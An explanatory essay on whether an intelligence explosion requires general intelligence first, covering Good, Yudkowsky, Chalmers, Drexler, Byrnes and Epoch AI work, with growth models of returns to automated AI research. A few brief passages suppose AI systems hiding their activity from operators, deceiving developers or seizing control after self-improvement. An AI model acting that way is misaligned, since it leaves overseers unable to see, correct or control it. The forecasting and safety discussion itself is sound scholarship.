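# Whether an Intelligence Explosion Requires General Intelligence First

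## What an intelligence explosion is, and the two questions about general intelligence

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build still better ones, compressing years of AI progress into months or less. The idea dates from the 1960s and was speculative for decades, but what it would take to start the loop is now a practical question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and that the leading companies aim to automate the rest of the work too.

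Many writers assume that an intelligence explosion would require general intelligence, meaning the ability to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work at human level or better. This assumption involves two questions. The necessity question is whether the loop of AI systems building better AI systems can start only once a system with general intelligence exists, or whether systems good at AI research alone could start it. AI research here covers all the work of building better AI systems, including ideas, code, data, experiments, training and evaluation. The sufficiency question is whether general intelligence would be enough to start the loop. The two questions can have different answers, but the classic argument for an intelligence explosion does not distinguish them.

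### Good's argument

That argument comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that most later writers date to 1965, needed only a paragraph for it. With the unstated links filled in, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Suppose people build one.
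2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. The machine is therefore a better designer than the people who built it.
3. Those people managed to design this machine. A better designer can do better, so the machine can design one superior to itself.
4. The superior machine is a better designer again, and the step repeats.
5. Intelligence climbs far past the human level.

Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study from Oxford, that Good only implies the repetition. Good nonetheless called the outcome unquestionable. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century, in a passage Vernor Vinge quoted in *Technological Singularity*.

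The premise is a machine that beats people at everything, but the loop depends only on its skill at designing machines. A machine that designed machines better than people do would be enough, even if it were no better than people at chess, poetry or diplomacy.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, judged Good's condition sufficient but "far more than necessary", noting that an AI might be very good at computer science and still poor at charming or manipulating people. He also tried to set upper and lower bounds on the ability needed. His upper bound was an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking faster than any person, running in many parallel copies, and working on AI design. If that could not build something better than itself, people could not either. His lower bound was natural selection, which has no foresight but still produced human minds,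 though this took a vast amount of trial and error (a naive estimate is 10^30 to 10^40 organisms). His median guess was that the self-improvement loop needs much more than an improved optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, and significantly less than the fast von Neumann. Yudkowsky also gave the opposing case. Mice would hardly do better than chance at modifying mice, and an AI below the level of a competent computer scientist might be just as unable to advance its own development.

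All of this concerns how good a system must be at AI design, but leaves open how much else it must be good at to reach that level. I. J. Good listed machine design as one intellectual activity among many, but in practice it involves choosing problems, interpreting ambiguous evidence and deciding which experiments to run with limited computing time. If a system can acquire those skills only as part of a general intellect, then an intelligence explosion does require general intelligence first. Most of the dispute over whether general intelligence is necessary is about whether a system can have those skills without it.

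The dispute over whether general intelligence is enough for an explosion is about whether machines would keep designing better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It may not if new ideas become harder to find or a scarce input limits the loop. Each machine might design a better one, but by a smaller margin every time. In the extreme case, which Yudkowsky calls the "intelligence fizzle", performance rises only with the logarithm of the work invested, and millions of artificial von Neumanns achieve little more than one would.

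### Four combinations of answers

The two questions give four possible positions, and each predicts a different order of events.

| Is general intelligence necessary? Sufficient? | Order of events | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary and sufficient | General intelligence arrives, and the explosion follows soon after | The last gaps in what AI systems can do, in any field, begin to close |
| Necessary, not sufficient | General intelligence arrives; the explosion comes later or never | With general systems already at work, AI progress starts to speed up |
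| Sufficient, not necessary | Research-only systems or general ones start the explosion, whichever come first; general intelligence may be its product | AI systems take over AI research inside the laboratories, whatever they still fail at elsewhere |
| Neither | No fixed order; the strength of the feedback decides | Each gain in AI capability adds more to research output than the last one did |

The choice matters most for how a forecaster interprets an AI system's failures. A forecaster who thinks general intelligence is necessary can be reassured when a leading system fails at an ordinary office task, because a precondition is still missing. But if research ability alone can start the loop, that failure isn't reassuring. The forecaster would do better to look inside the AI companies, where most of the relevant evidence is, though outsiders see little of it.

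The two questions also differ in how events could settle them. A single explosion that began with narrow systems would show that general intelligence is not necessary. Showing that it is not sufficient is harder, because someone who believes it is can always reply that the general systems have not yet had enough time.

Loose definitions can settle either question by accident. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Under that definition, no loop that starts with less than human-level AI counts as an intelligence explosion, so the answer to the necessity question is yes by definition. The sufficiency question depends on whether the definition includes how AI is used. Cunningham and colleagues separate the ability to do research from its use, since AI systems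 might match human researchers at equal cost while regulation or slow adoption keeps people in the jobs. A general system that nobody puts to work on AI would not start an intelligence explosion, but that is a fact about policy. Yudkowsky advises asking first how fast a system could improve if it were trying to, and considering monitoring and restraint afterwards. The sufficiency question makes most sense when asked that way.

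### Three senses of general intelligence

"General intelligence" most often means human-level ability across a broad range of tasks. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that performs at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are.

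A different tradition treats generality as the ability to learn. The Legg-Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as a theoretical anchor, is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. The agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, is a mathematical ideal that computers can only approximate. Because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method rather than with the finished model. François Chollet holds a similar view, according to Ord. He measures intelligence as capability per unit of input, where the inputs include training data, built-in knowledge and computing power. A system that needed enormous inputs to acquire a thousand skills could therefore score badly on this measure despite its breadth.

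Forecasting surveys often use a more demanding, economic definition. Respondents estimate when machines will be able to do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition covers all tasks or occupations rather than most, compares machines with people who do the job for a living, and includes cost.

Suppose an intelligence explosion is set off by a system that does every part of AI research as well as the best people and picks up unfamiliar techniques from a handful of examples, but has never learned law, accountancy or teaching. By the standard of breadth, the explosion began without general intelligence, so the claim that general intelligence is necessary is false. This is even clearer by the economic standard. But someone who defines general intelligence as a capacity to learn can fairly say that the system had it all along, and that its quick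 learning is what made it a good researcher. On that definition, the explosion is consistent with the necessity claim.

Whether general intelligence is sufficient for an intelligence explosion also depends on the definition. The median person cannot do AI research, so a system at the median level on most tasks might contribute nothing to the feedback loop. But AI research is an occupation, so a system that meets the economic standard can by definition replace the researchers at lower cost. This is full automation of AI research, meaning that AI systems do every task in it at least as well as people and at no greater cost. Whether an explosion follows then depends only on how strong the feedback is. General intelligence defined as the full range of human intellectual work also includes AI research, so it is a fairer test of sufficiency than the median standard.

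### Three senses of explosion

Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Ord gives a simple example of how a model can produce this result, taken from the work of Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The same researchers, running twice as fast, need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and after four years the speed is infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to actually happen. Modellers expect their equations to fail before then and use them for the period they fit.

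He also shows that infinite capability is harder to reach than the standard equations suggest. Real improvement comes in rounds, and each round takes time, which he calls the generation time. If that time has a minimum above zero, only finitely many rounds fit before a given date, so capability stays finite no matter how much each round adds. Growth can still be faster than any exponential. Yudkowsky's example of the first nuclear reactor shows how much delay matters. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, some of them after a delay, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached that figure on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

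Self-sustaining acceleration is a weaker condition. It means that AI progress keeps speeding up even without growth in the number of human researchers or in computing power, because improvements in AI are enough to drive it. A feedback loop does not guarantee this, since it may be too weak to offset diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the condition can also hold for a while and then stop holding.

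Chan and colleagues define an explosion differently, as AI compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. This definition is the most useful for most purposes, partly because it depends least on the scale used to measure progress. Ord illustrates the problem of scale with chess. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether AI progress is "accelerating" can therefore depend on the choice of scale. Compression compares two dates for reaching the same point, and changing the scale does not change those dates.

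### The growth equation and the meaning of r

The mathematics of the sufficiency question comes from the economics of innovation. In a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, technology A improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where L is research labour and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. For AI, A can stand for software efficiency: how much AI work a given stock of chips supplies. The exponent λ captures the loss from researchers duplicating one another's work. At λ = 1 there is no loss; at λ = 0.8, twice as many researchers produce about 1.74 times as much progress. The exponent β captures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, with the same number of researchers, every doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29%.

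With a fixed human workforce, growth in this model always slows. Full automation changes that, because the workforce becomes the chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on them, L = CA. Holding compute C fixed isolates what software can do alone, a case known as a software intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues think it deserves particular attention because companies can put better software to work almost at once, whereas new chips and data centres take years. Substituting for L gives

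dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate, δC^λ A^(λ−β). It rises with A exactly when λ is greater than β, or in other words when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

This ratio is the returns to research effort: the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Why 1 should be the dividing line is easy to see. A doubling of research labour can sustain r further doublings of efficiency before growth drops below its old pace. Under full automation, each doubling of efficiency itself supplies one doubling of labour. If that new labour can pay for more than one further doubling, the pace rises, and if it pays for less, the pace falls. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. It crosses 1 at the same point, but the numbers are not interchangeable.)

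Two cases make the difference concrete. Each doubling of A multiplies the length of the next doubling by 2^(β−λ). With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, r is 1.6 and each doubling takes about 0.81 times as long as the last. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, r is 0.8 and each takes about 1.07 times as long. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the lengths in months are these:

| Doubling of software efficiency | r = 1.6 | r = 0.8 |
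|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Third | 7.9 | 13.8 |
| Fifth | 5.2 | 15.8 |
| Tenth | 1.8 | 22.4 |
| All ten together | 56 | 167 |

Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take under five years with r = 1.6 and almost fourteen in the other case. With r = 1.6, the doubling times shrink so fast that even an endless series of them would add up to only about five years and four months, so the equation reaches infinity in finite time. It stops being believable before then, because the tenth doubling takes less than two months, while training a frontier model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Companies could avoid part of that delay by improving a model they have already trained, but nobody knows how much this would help.

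An explosion in the sense of compression is possible even if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Such companies now employ thousands. With λ = 0.4, a sudden thousandfold increase in labour would make progress about sixteen times faster. If r = 0.8, progress would then slow by about 7% with each doubling, but the first ten doublings would still take less than eleven months, compared with ten years at the old pace. Chan and colleagues say that a software-driven explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration. This is compatible with an explosion when r is below 1 if the jump itself counts as a short burst of such acceleration, since better AI caused it. The value of r describes whether progress speeds up or slows down after automation,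 but not how fast it is at that moment, which may matter more.

The equation assumes that AI does all of the research. Partial automation, where people still do some of the tasks, needs a more complicated model. The equation also has no term for the computing power that experiments use. Economists have tested models of this type against growth of a few per cent a year, so a thousandfold jump in labour is far outside the tested range. Estimates of r for AI research are uncertain enough to fall on both sides of 1.

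Another limitation, which bears directly on generality, is that A measures efficiency, so the equation describes growth in the supply of AI labour at a given level of ability. Ord therefore suggests "labour explosion" as the more accurate name. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones doing so. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Ord argues that in fields without such checks, even a system with unlimited effective compute might remain less capable than a person.

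## The view that useful research ability arrives only with general intelligence

Anyone who thinks an intelligence explosion requires general intelligence first has to explain why a system could not be very good at AI research and poor at most other things. Three explanations are common. One is that AI systems of any kind achieve little until they pass a threshold. Another is that original research depends on general intelligence, which is a distinct mechanism that a system either has or lacks. A third is that a researcher's job is so varied that a system able to do all of it could do most other jobs too. The third is the strongest, but it supports a narrower conclusion than its proponents draw.

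### A threshold of usefulness

*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), an IBM lecture, gives an early version of the threshold argument, several years before Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines. Most of the lecture is about an early type of artificial neural network, but the last page discusses the "explosion" that would follow once somebody built, for perhaps $100 million, a machine able to design a better one. Good guessed that no mechanical brain would be "really useful" until it was near the "critical size". If so, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

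He offered no argument for the guess, and three years later he described a future that fits it badly. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) allowed that machine intelligence might hit a ceiling, leaving machines with a "modicum of intelligence" and an immense memory. He thought such machines would still almost certainly transform scientific research. They would also translate languages and write music and poetry, most of it uninspired. But he did not expect them to bring about the explosion. He bet that there was no such ceiling, but if there was, his main hope for explosive progress was specially bred human geniuses. Defenders of the necessity view now say something close to this about language models, that they can be very useful without causing an explosion.

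In his commentary on *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky supplied the argument that Good had left out (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano had reasoned that before any incredibly intelligent AI there will be a slightly worse one, which would change the world almost as much. Yudkowsky agreed that the slightly worse system would exist but denied that its effects would be nearly as large. He noted that an almost critical pile existed an hour before the first nuclear pile in Chicago went critical, but earlier nuclear systems produced little net power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, came before AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods.

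He gave three reasons why a near miss may have little effect:

- A system built on 19 of the 20 critical ideas need not perform 95% as well. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added little to existing AI technology, in his view, and still broke the trend in computer Go.
- The surroundings can impose a threshold. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has reason to wait, and one that can hide everything has reason to act. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if design is not what delays vaccines.
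- Self-improvement changes what a small advance is worth. A laboratory might use one system on a dozen side projects and then set its slightly better successor to work on rebuilding itself.

Yudkowsky relied on a separate argument, about chimpanzees, to connect the threshold to generality. He estimated that their brains have at least 95% of the technology of human brains, yet they have far less than 10% of humanity's impact. Building a nuclear plant requires physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and evolution prepared no animal for any of them. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so he argued that a small change to a brain like a chimpanzee's must have opened up all of those fields together, and that a small change to an AI system might do the same. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers aim for it throughout. Yudkowsky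 granted that this should alter the curve somewhat. He also granted that GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, already had a shallow kind of generality, and that its training method follows a somewhat smoother path than evolution did.

These examples show that a sudden jump is possible, which was all Yudkowsky claimed for his concrete scenarios, but they don't show how often such jumps happen. In a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky was overestimating even AlphaGo's jump.

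The nuclear example also supports the need for general intelligence less than it seems to. A pile goes critical when the number of new neutrons per neutron passes 1, much as r does in the growth equation, but the pile does not change in kind. A collection of AI research tools could pass a similar point while still being unable to do most jobs.

Taken literally, the claim that AI is of little use below the threshold is already false, since AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Defenders answer that AI can help with tasks without making progress self-sustaining. Compilers and search engines have helped AI researchers for decades, but progress would still stop if the researchers stopped work. This answer is fair, but it replaces the original prediction that early systems would be nearly useless with the prediction that they may be very useful, but self-sustaining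 acceleration will not begin until general systems arrive. Testing this new prediction requires measuring the pace of progress and separating AI's contribution from that of people and hardware, which is much harder than noticing that a tool is useful.

### General intelligence as a distinct mechanism

Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, makes the boldest claim of this kind: general intelligence is binary, and a system without it cannot contribute much to intellectual progress. He uses the term in the learning sense, for a universal capacity to understand and act in any environment, including unfamiliar fields of science. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

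1. Some capabilities are all-or-nothing. A system for manipulating data either is Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory, or it is not. Very simple systems can qualify.
2. People seem to have a similar universality. They group things into abstractions and then reason about the abstractions directly, so that a mass of traders becomes a market and a series of chess moves becomes a strategy. With pen and paper to extend their memory, they can in principle model anything.
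3. An agent in a world too large to fit in its mind has to rely on such abstractions. It cannot know in advance what the next one will be like, so it must be able to handle any.
4. There is therefore one mechanism for being generally capable. People have it, and any generally capable AI would need it.

In the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, he divided the requirement in two. A universal system must be able to describe any new environment, and it must have an algorithm that can use any such description to make plans. With only the first ability, it could represent a new field of science but could not act on that representation.

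On this view, an AI system can't be good at research alone. Inventing a new field of mathematics requires working with abstractions nobody has used before. Ruthenis argues that a system that can't do this is "not much use", while one that can has the machinery for everything else, including deceiving its developers.

Ruthenis explains the apparent skill of language models without that machinery. A model told that a variable with a nonsense name equals −1 can add 3 to it and get 2, even though the name probably never appeared in its training. He thinks this works because training has built a module for arithmetic with an empty slot for a variable's name. Above that sits a module for solving equations, and above that one for mathematical reasoning, each with its own slots. The model, on his account, can fill slots in ways that training prepared, but it cannot build new modules. In psychologists'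 terms, it has crystallised intelligence (stored knowledge and skills) but no fluid intelligence (the ability to work out something new).

One commenter agreed that universality is binary but not that anything dramatic follows. The commenter argued that underlying qualities, such as how complex and general a system's learned rules are, could grow steadily until the system counts as universal, with no jump in ability at that point. Ruthenis answered that universality lets a system build new abstractions on its earlier ones without waiting for trial and error to correct it. The commenter replied that a positive feedback loop would exist well before then, because better AI already gives human researchers better assistance, and that it is not clear why the new loop should be much stronger.

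A gradual improvement in reliability can produce a sudden jump in useful research ability. Suppose a research project has a hundred steps, and a mistake at any of them ruins it. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes about 0.6% of such projects. At 99% it completes 37%, and at 99.9% it completes 90%. Someone who saw only the finished projects might think the system had gained a new ability, when it had only become more reliable. Still, usefulness on long projects would arrive quickly, which counts against expecting a gentle transition. The jump would be smaller for a system that notices and repairs its mistakes, because it would not need such high reliability at each step.

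Another commenter questioned where the threshold lies, pointing out that tiny systems can be Turing-complete, including a one-dimensional pattern of cells that follows a few fixed rules. If intelligence is similar, AI may have passed the threshold long ago, possibly with the neural networks of the 1990s. The commenter also noted that logic, planning, strategic games, language and art had each seemed to need some core of generality until programs managed them without it. Ruthenis replied that if no such property existed, people would find much of the world incomprehensible. They would, for instance, watch octopuses succeed by methods that no human could work out. This argument gives some evidence that human understanding has a very wide reach, but none that the capacity appears in one step or that a system needs all of it to improve a training method.

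Ruthenis allows that general intelligence might at first have little effect on what a system does, because the mechanism might have little computing power or seldom be in use, so that older habits still produce most of the behaviour. He notes that modern humans spent thousands of years as hunter-gatherers before they built civilisations. This allowance protects the claim from counterexamples but makes it very hard to test. A language model that masters a new game may only be combining two games it knows. Founding a new science would be proof, but by his account only a system already far beyond people could do that on request. He concedes that nobody can reliably tell an advanced system without general intelligence from a weak one that has it.

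If most AI research did not require general intelligence, it would matter less whether a system had it. Some research does require new concepts. Much of the rest consists of writing code, preparing data, running experiments and adjusting known methods, and crystallised skill may be enough for these. A proponent of the binary view can still argue that AI-driven research would run out of new ideas without a general intelligence. That might be true, but human researchers could supply those ideas for some time.

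*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) takes a similar position. Byrnes believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units that start out more or less random and learn everything from vision to rocket design. The genome behind it is small, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, so he concludes that the recipe cannot be very complicated.

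Byrnes argues that language models owe nearly all their power to imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but limits them to a level near existing human knowledge. Children are not limited in this way. Those who grow up without exposure to a grammatical language invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas a language model trained on no grammatical text would never produce any. Byrnes compares the future system to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself and, once it had reached the level of a skilled person, needed little more work to go far beyond it.

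Byrnes expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first impressive version of the new system and superintelligence, which he defines as AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially all fields. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that starts from language models, the same stretch takes millions of person-years. Byrnes estimates that the transition would take two years or less. He also guesses that one consumer graphics card could train such a system to human level.

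The feedback loop plays almost no part in Byrnes's account. He thinks the jump would come even if AI did none of the research, because people would make it by finding the right algorithm. In his account, an AI good enough to replace AI researchers would owe that ability to a competence that extends to every other field, so the critical step would already be over. Self-improvement might then shorten the last stretch. General intelligence does come first here, but mainly through a human discovery and its quick refinement. Most of what Byrnes describes is therefore not an intelligence explosion, if that term means AI systems building better AI systems.

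Whether an intelligence explosion requires general intelligence first depends largely on who discovers the new algorithm. Byrnes expects language models to help only in the way that programming environments and search engines do. If they found the algorithm by themselves, he is "not sure I even care", since he is writing about what happens after the discovery. But in that case, systems without general intelligence in his sense would have done the decisive AI research, and the claim that general intelligence must come first would be false.

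Ryan, a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, argued that weaker versions of the new system would come first and that developers could combine them with language models. He expected someone with a much larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He doubted that a simple core implies quick progress, since a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, which still took many years to develop. He also questioned the comparison with AlphaZero. He estimated that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play in Go probably takes 30 to 300 times as much computation, and noted that Go programs had already spent years within the human range.

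Byrnes answered that weaker versions would exist, but that until the algorithm was nearly finished they would do nothing language models couldn't do. Another commenter objected that evolution works by small improvements, so the brain's algorithm must consist of parts that were each useful when they appeared. The reply was an analogy with the steam engine. Engineers developed it gradually, but someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

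That analogy makes a late jump believable, but it does not show that language models lack anything essential. Byrnes says that he will not argue for that premise in the post, and that events will probably settle it soon. It would count heavily against him if language models carried out AI research from start to finish without people, but not if they only gave more of the kind of help they give now. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that even if language models do fall short, there is no compelling reason to expect something much better within five or ten years, because neuroscientists have been looking for the brain's method for a long time. Byrnes guesses that it will take 5 to 25 years.

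### The breadth of a researcher's job

The argument from breadth is based on the range of tasks that researchers do. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett (2025) took 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists and asked which ones need only abstract reasoning, such as writing, coding or mathematics. They counted six, including only one of the five most important tasks. They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, classify the tasks of 12 research occupations. It classified much of the work as needing physical presence or the skilled, independent use of a computer.

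They conclude from this that a system able to do a researcher's whole job would have to operate software by itself, coordinate with a team, keep a complicated project on course for a long time and, in many fields, handle equipment. A system that could do all of that could also do most other jobs. They therefore forecast that AI will automate a large share of ordinary work before it takes over research.

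However, medical scientists are a poor stand-in for AI researchers. The survey rates the safe handling of toxic materials as medical scientists' most important task, while AI researchers run nearly all their experiments on computers. Much of the case against early automation depends on laboratory work, so it doesn't apply to AI research.

Besides choosing problems and rationing computing time, an AI researcher has to keep a project going for months, notice when a good result comes from a bug, and change the plan when the evidence changes. Engineers, analysts and managers need much the same abilities. A system that had them all could probably learn those jobs even if nobody had trained it for them. So the argument still supports a more modest version of Erdil and Barnett's claim, that a system able to do all of AI research could do most work done at a computer, or could soon learn to. The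 argument gives little reason to think such a system could do nursing or plumbing, but the system would still be close to generally intelligent.

The weakest point in this view is the assumption that good judgement carries over from one field to another. It often doesn't in people. A scientist who is excellent at choosing experiments may be a bad judge of a lawsuit or a business plan, because that skill comes from years in one field. An AI system might similarly learn judgement about AI research from a very large number of AI experiments whose results a computer can score. It could then be excellent at research without being good at other work, such as management.

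The forecast that AI will automate ordinary jobs before research depends on money as well as ability. Erdil and Barnett note that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so most of the revenue from automation lies outside research. But an AI company can use a new model for its own research without finding customers or waiting for other firms to reorganise. A system capable of most office work could therefore have its first large effects inside the company that built it. Most people would then see no wave of automation before AI began to affect research, even though useful research ability had arrived only with general intelligence.

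The breadth argument should therefore be judged by what AI systems can do, whatever their owners use them for. It would fail if a system could run AI research from the choice of question to the finished result, without human help, and still could not learn ordinary office work. No existing system provides that test. Owen and Bye (2026), also of Epoch AI, answer "Not yet" to the question of whether AI can automate AI research. Help with separate research tasks does not count against the argument, because Erdil and Barnett make a claim about the whole job. The argument therefore holds up better than Good's critical size, which in its original form is contradicted by the usefulness of present systems, and better than a binary property that nobody knows how to detect.

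This view also affects predictions about timing. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work. AI research is largely remote work, so its full automation should come no later than that. If it requires general intelligence, it should not come much earlier either. Otherwise, a forecast for remote work in general is of little use in predicting when AI research will be automated.

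All of this concerns full automation, but an explosion might start with partial automation. Erdil and Barnett argue against this too, because they saw no dramatic acceleration when software libraries, and more recently language models, automated much of the programming in research. They infer that research tasks depend on one another, so the ones people still do hold back the rest. If that is right, an explosion cannot start until AI can do the last and most varied parts of the job, which are the parts most likely to need general intelligence. But how much the remaining tasks slow research depends on how much of the work they make up. If AI did nine tenths of the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go ten times faster, leaving aside the computing time for experiments. Three years of progress would then take less than four months, with people still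 doing everything that required general intelligence.

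## The view that automating AI research alone is enough

On the opposing view, AI research is one occupation among many, and AI systems need only its skills to build successively better AI systems. A system could therefore start an intelligence explosion while being useless at law, sales or nursing. The case for this view has a logical part and a practical part. The logical part, that Good's argument works without general intelligence, is more secure than the practical part, which concerns what AI research demands.

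### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

The logical part comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. In *The Singularity* (2010), he first restated Good's argument in terms of intelligence. He called its most crucial assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. But some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing, especially outside human beings, so Chalmers rebuilt the argument without assuming that it is.

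The new version works with any specific ability that systems can have more or less of. Call the ability G, and let G(x) be the amount of it that system x has. Let G′(x) be the highest level of G in any system that x could create. G is self-amplifying, with people as the starting point, if two conditions hold. People must be able to create a system with more G than they have themselves. And in the line of systems that follows, G′ must rise at least in proportion to G, so that a system with 10% more G than another can create systems with at least 10% more G. Chalmers suggests programming ability as an example. He then adds a second ability, H, which stands for whatever people care about, such as doing science or some kind of reasoning. The argument is short:

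1. G is self-amplifying, starting from people.
2. In the systems that follow, a high enough level of G brings any given level of H.
3. Therefore, unless something intervenes, both G and H will rise far above human levels.

Suppose people can create a system with 1.1 times their own G. By the proportionality condition, that system can create one with at least 1.1 times its own G, and so on. A hundredfold increase takes at most 49 rounds. If each system can create one with twice its own G, seven rounds are enough. General intelligence appears nowhere in the argument. Premise 1 produces the explosion, and premise 2 only gives people a reason to care about it. Chalmers also shows that the premises can be weaker. They need to hold only for one type of system, such as one family of architectures, and only for as many rounds as it takes to get far past human level.

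He even allows that a system whose overall intelligence is far below human level could start the process, if it could improve itself or design better systems. But he is cautious about whether such systems will exist. People are the clearest example of something that could start the process, and his example of a less intelligent starter is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-improving program that nobody had built.

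The argument needs a further assumption about how long each round of improvement takes. Forty-nine rounds of ten years each would take almost five centuries, which is too slow to be an explosion. The argument also depends on gains that don't shrink. If the first round adds 10%, the next 5%, and each later round half as much as the one before, the total gain never passes about 21%. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the whole idea rests on implausible growth assumptions, and his targets include Chalmers's defence of it. But this criticism applies just as much to an explosion that starts with a general intelligence, so it is no reason to think that general intelligence must come first.

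A different gap matters more to whether general intelligence must come first. The argument shows that G is enough, if G exists, but not that a system could have G without nearly every other cognitive ability. Programming is only part of AI research. If building a better AI researcher also takes judgement that comes only with a general intellect, then any system with G would already have general intelligence. Chalmers leaves this open. When he discusses AI systems that people might deliberately limit for safety, he grants that the best path to intelligence may go through general intelligence, and adds that any explosion involving limited systems would be limited too.

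### Research as a collection of services

Drexler (2019) examines whether AI research can be separated from general ability in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He describes AI in terms of services, meaning tasks performed for a person or another program. On this view, AI research is a collection of tasks such as developing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network architectures and designing chips. He argues that these tasks are loosely coupled and that none "requires universal competence". Specialised tools can therefore take them over one at a time, while people do the rest and gradually move from writing the systems to describing what they want and judging the results.

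In this model, AI services improve one another, rather than a single machine rewriting itself. One service finds a better training method, and another tests it and adds it to a shared collection. Developers then use the method to train the next version of every service, including the one that found it, which becomes better at finding new methods. Drexler thinks this is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion because it extends what AI developers already do. In his view, combining these functions in one self-improving agent would be harder and would add nothing useful.

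He also argues that skill at improving algorithms has to come before broader superhuman skill, because in the usual story an AI system improves itself until it understands the world well enough to seize control of it. Developers who had a system at that early stage could use it right away for ordinary AI research. On this account, automated research might later produce a general agent, if anyone wanted one.

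The evidence in 2019 was modest. Drexler cited programs that searched automatically for good training settings, learning rules and network designs. People had to define what each program searched through, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. He thought that automating even these narrow searches could greatly speed up the testing of human ideas. He argued that AI research will eventually be fully automated because advances in AI will, step by step, automate every human task, including the remaining parts of AI research. That premise is much stronger than the research-only view requires, and it does not settle whether research will be automated early or late.

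The weak point is the claim that research tasks are loosely coupled. Whether a new training method works well can depend on the data and the architecture, and a disappointing result may come from any of the three. Somebody has to decide which explanation to pursue. Drexler allows for services that coordinate other services, but a service that coordinated a whole research programme would need the judgement that the breadth argument relies on, even if specialised services did the rest of the work.

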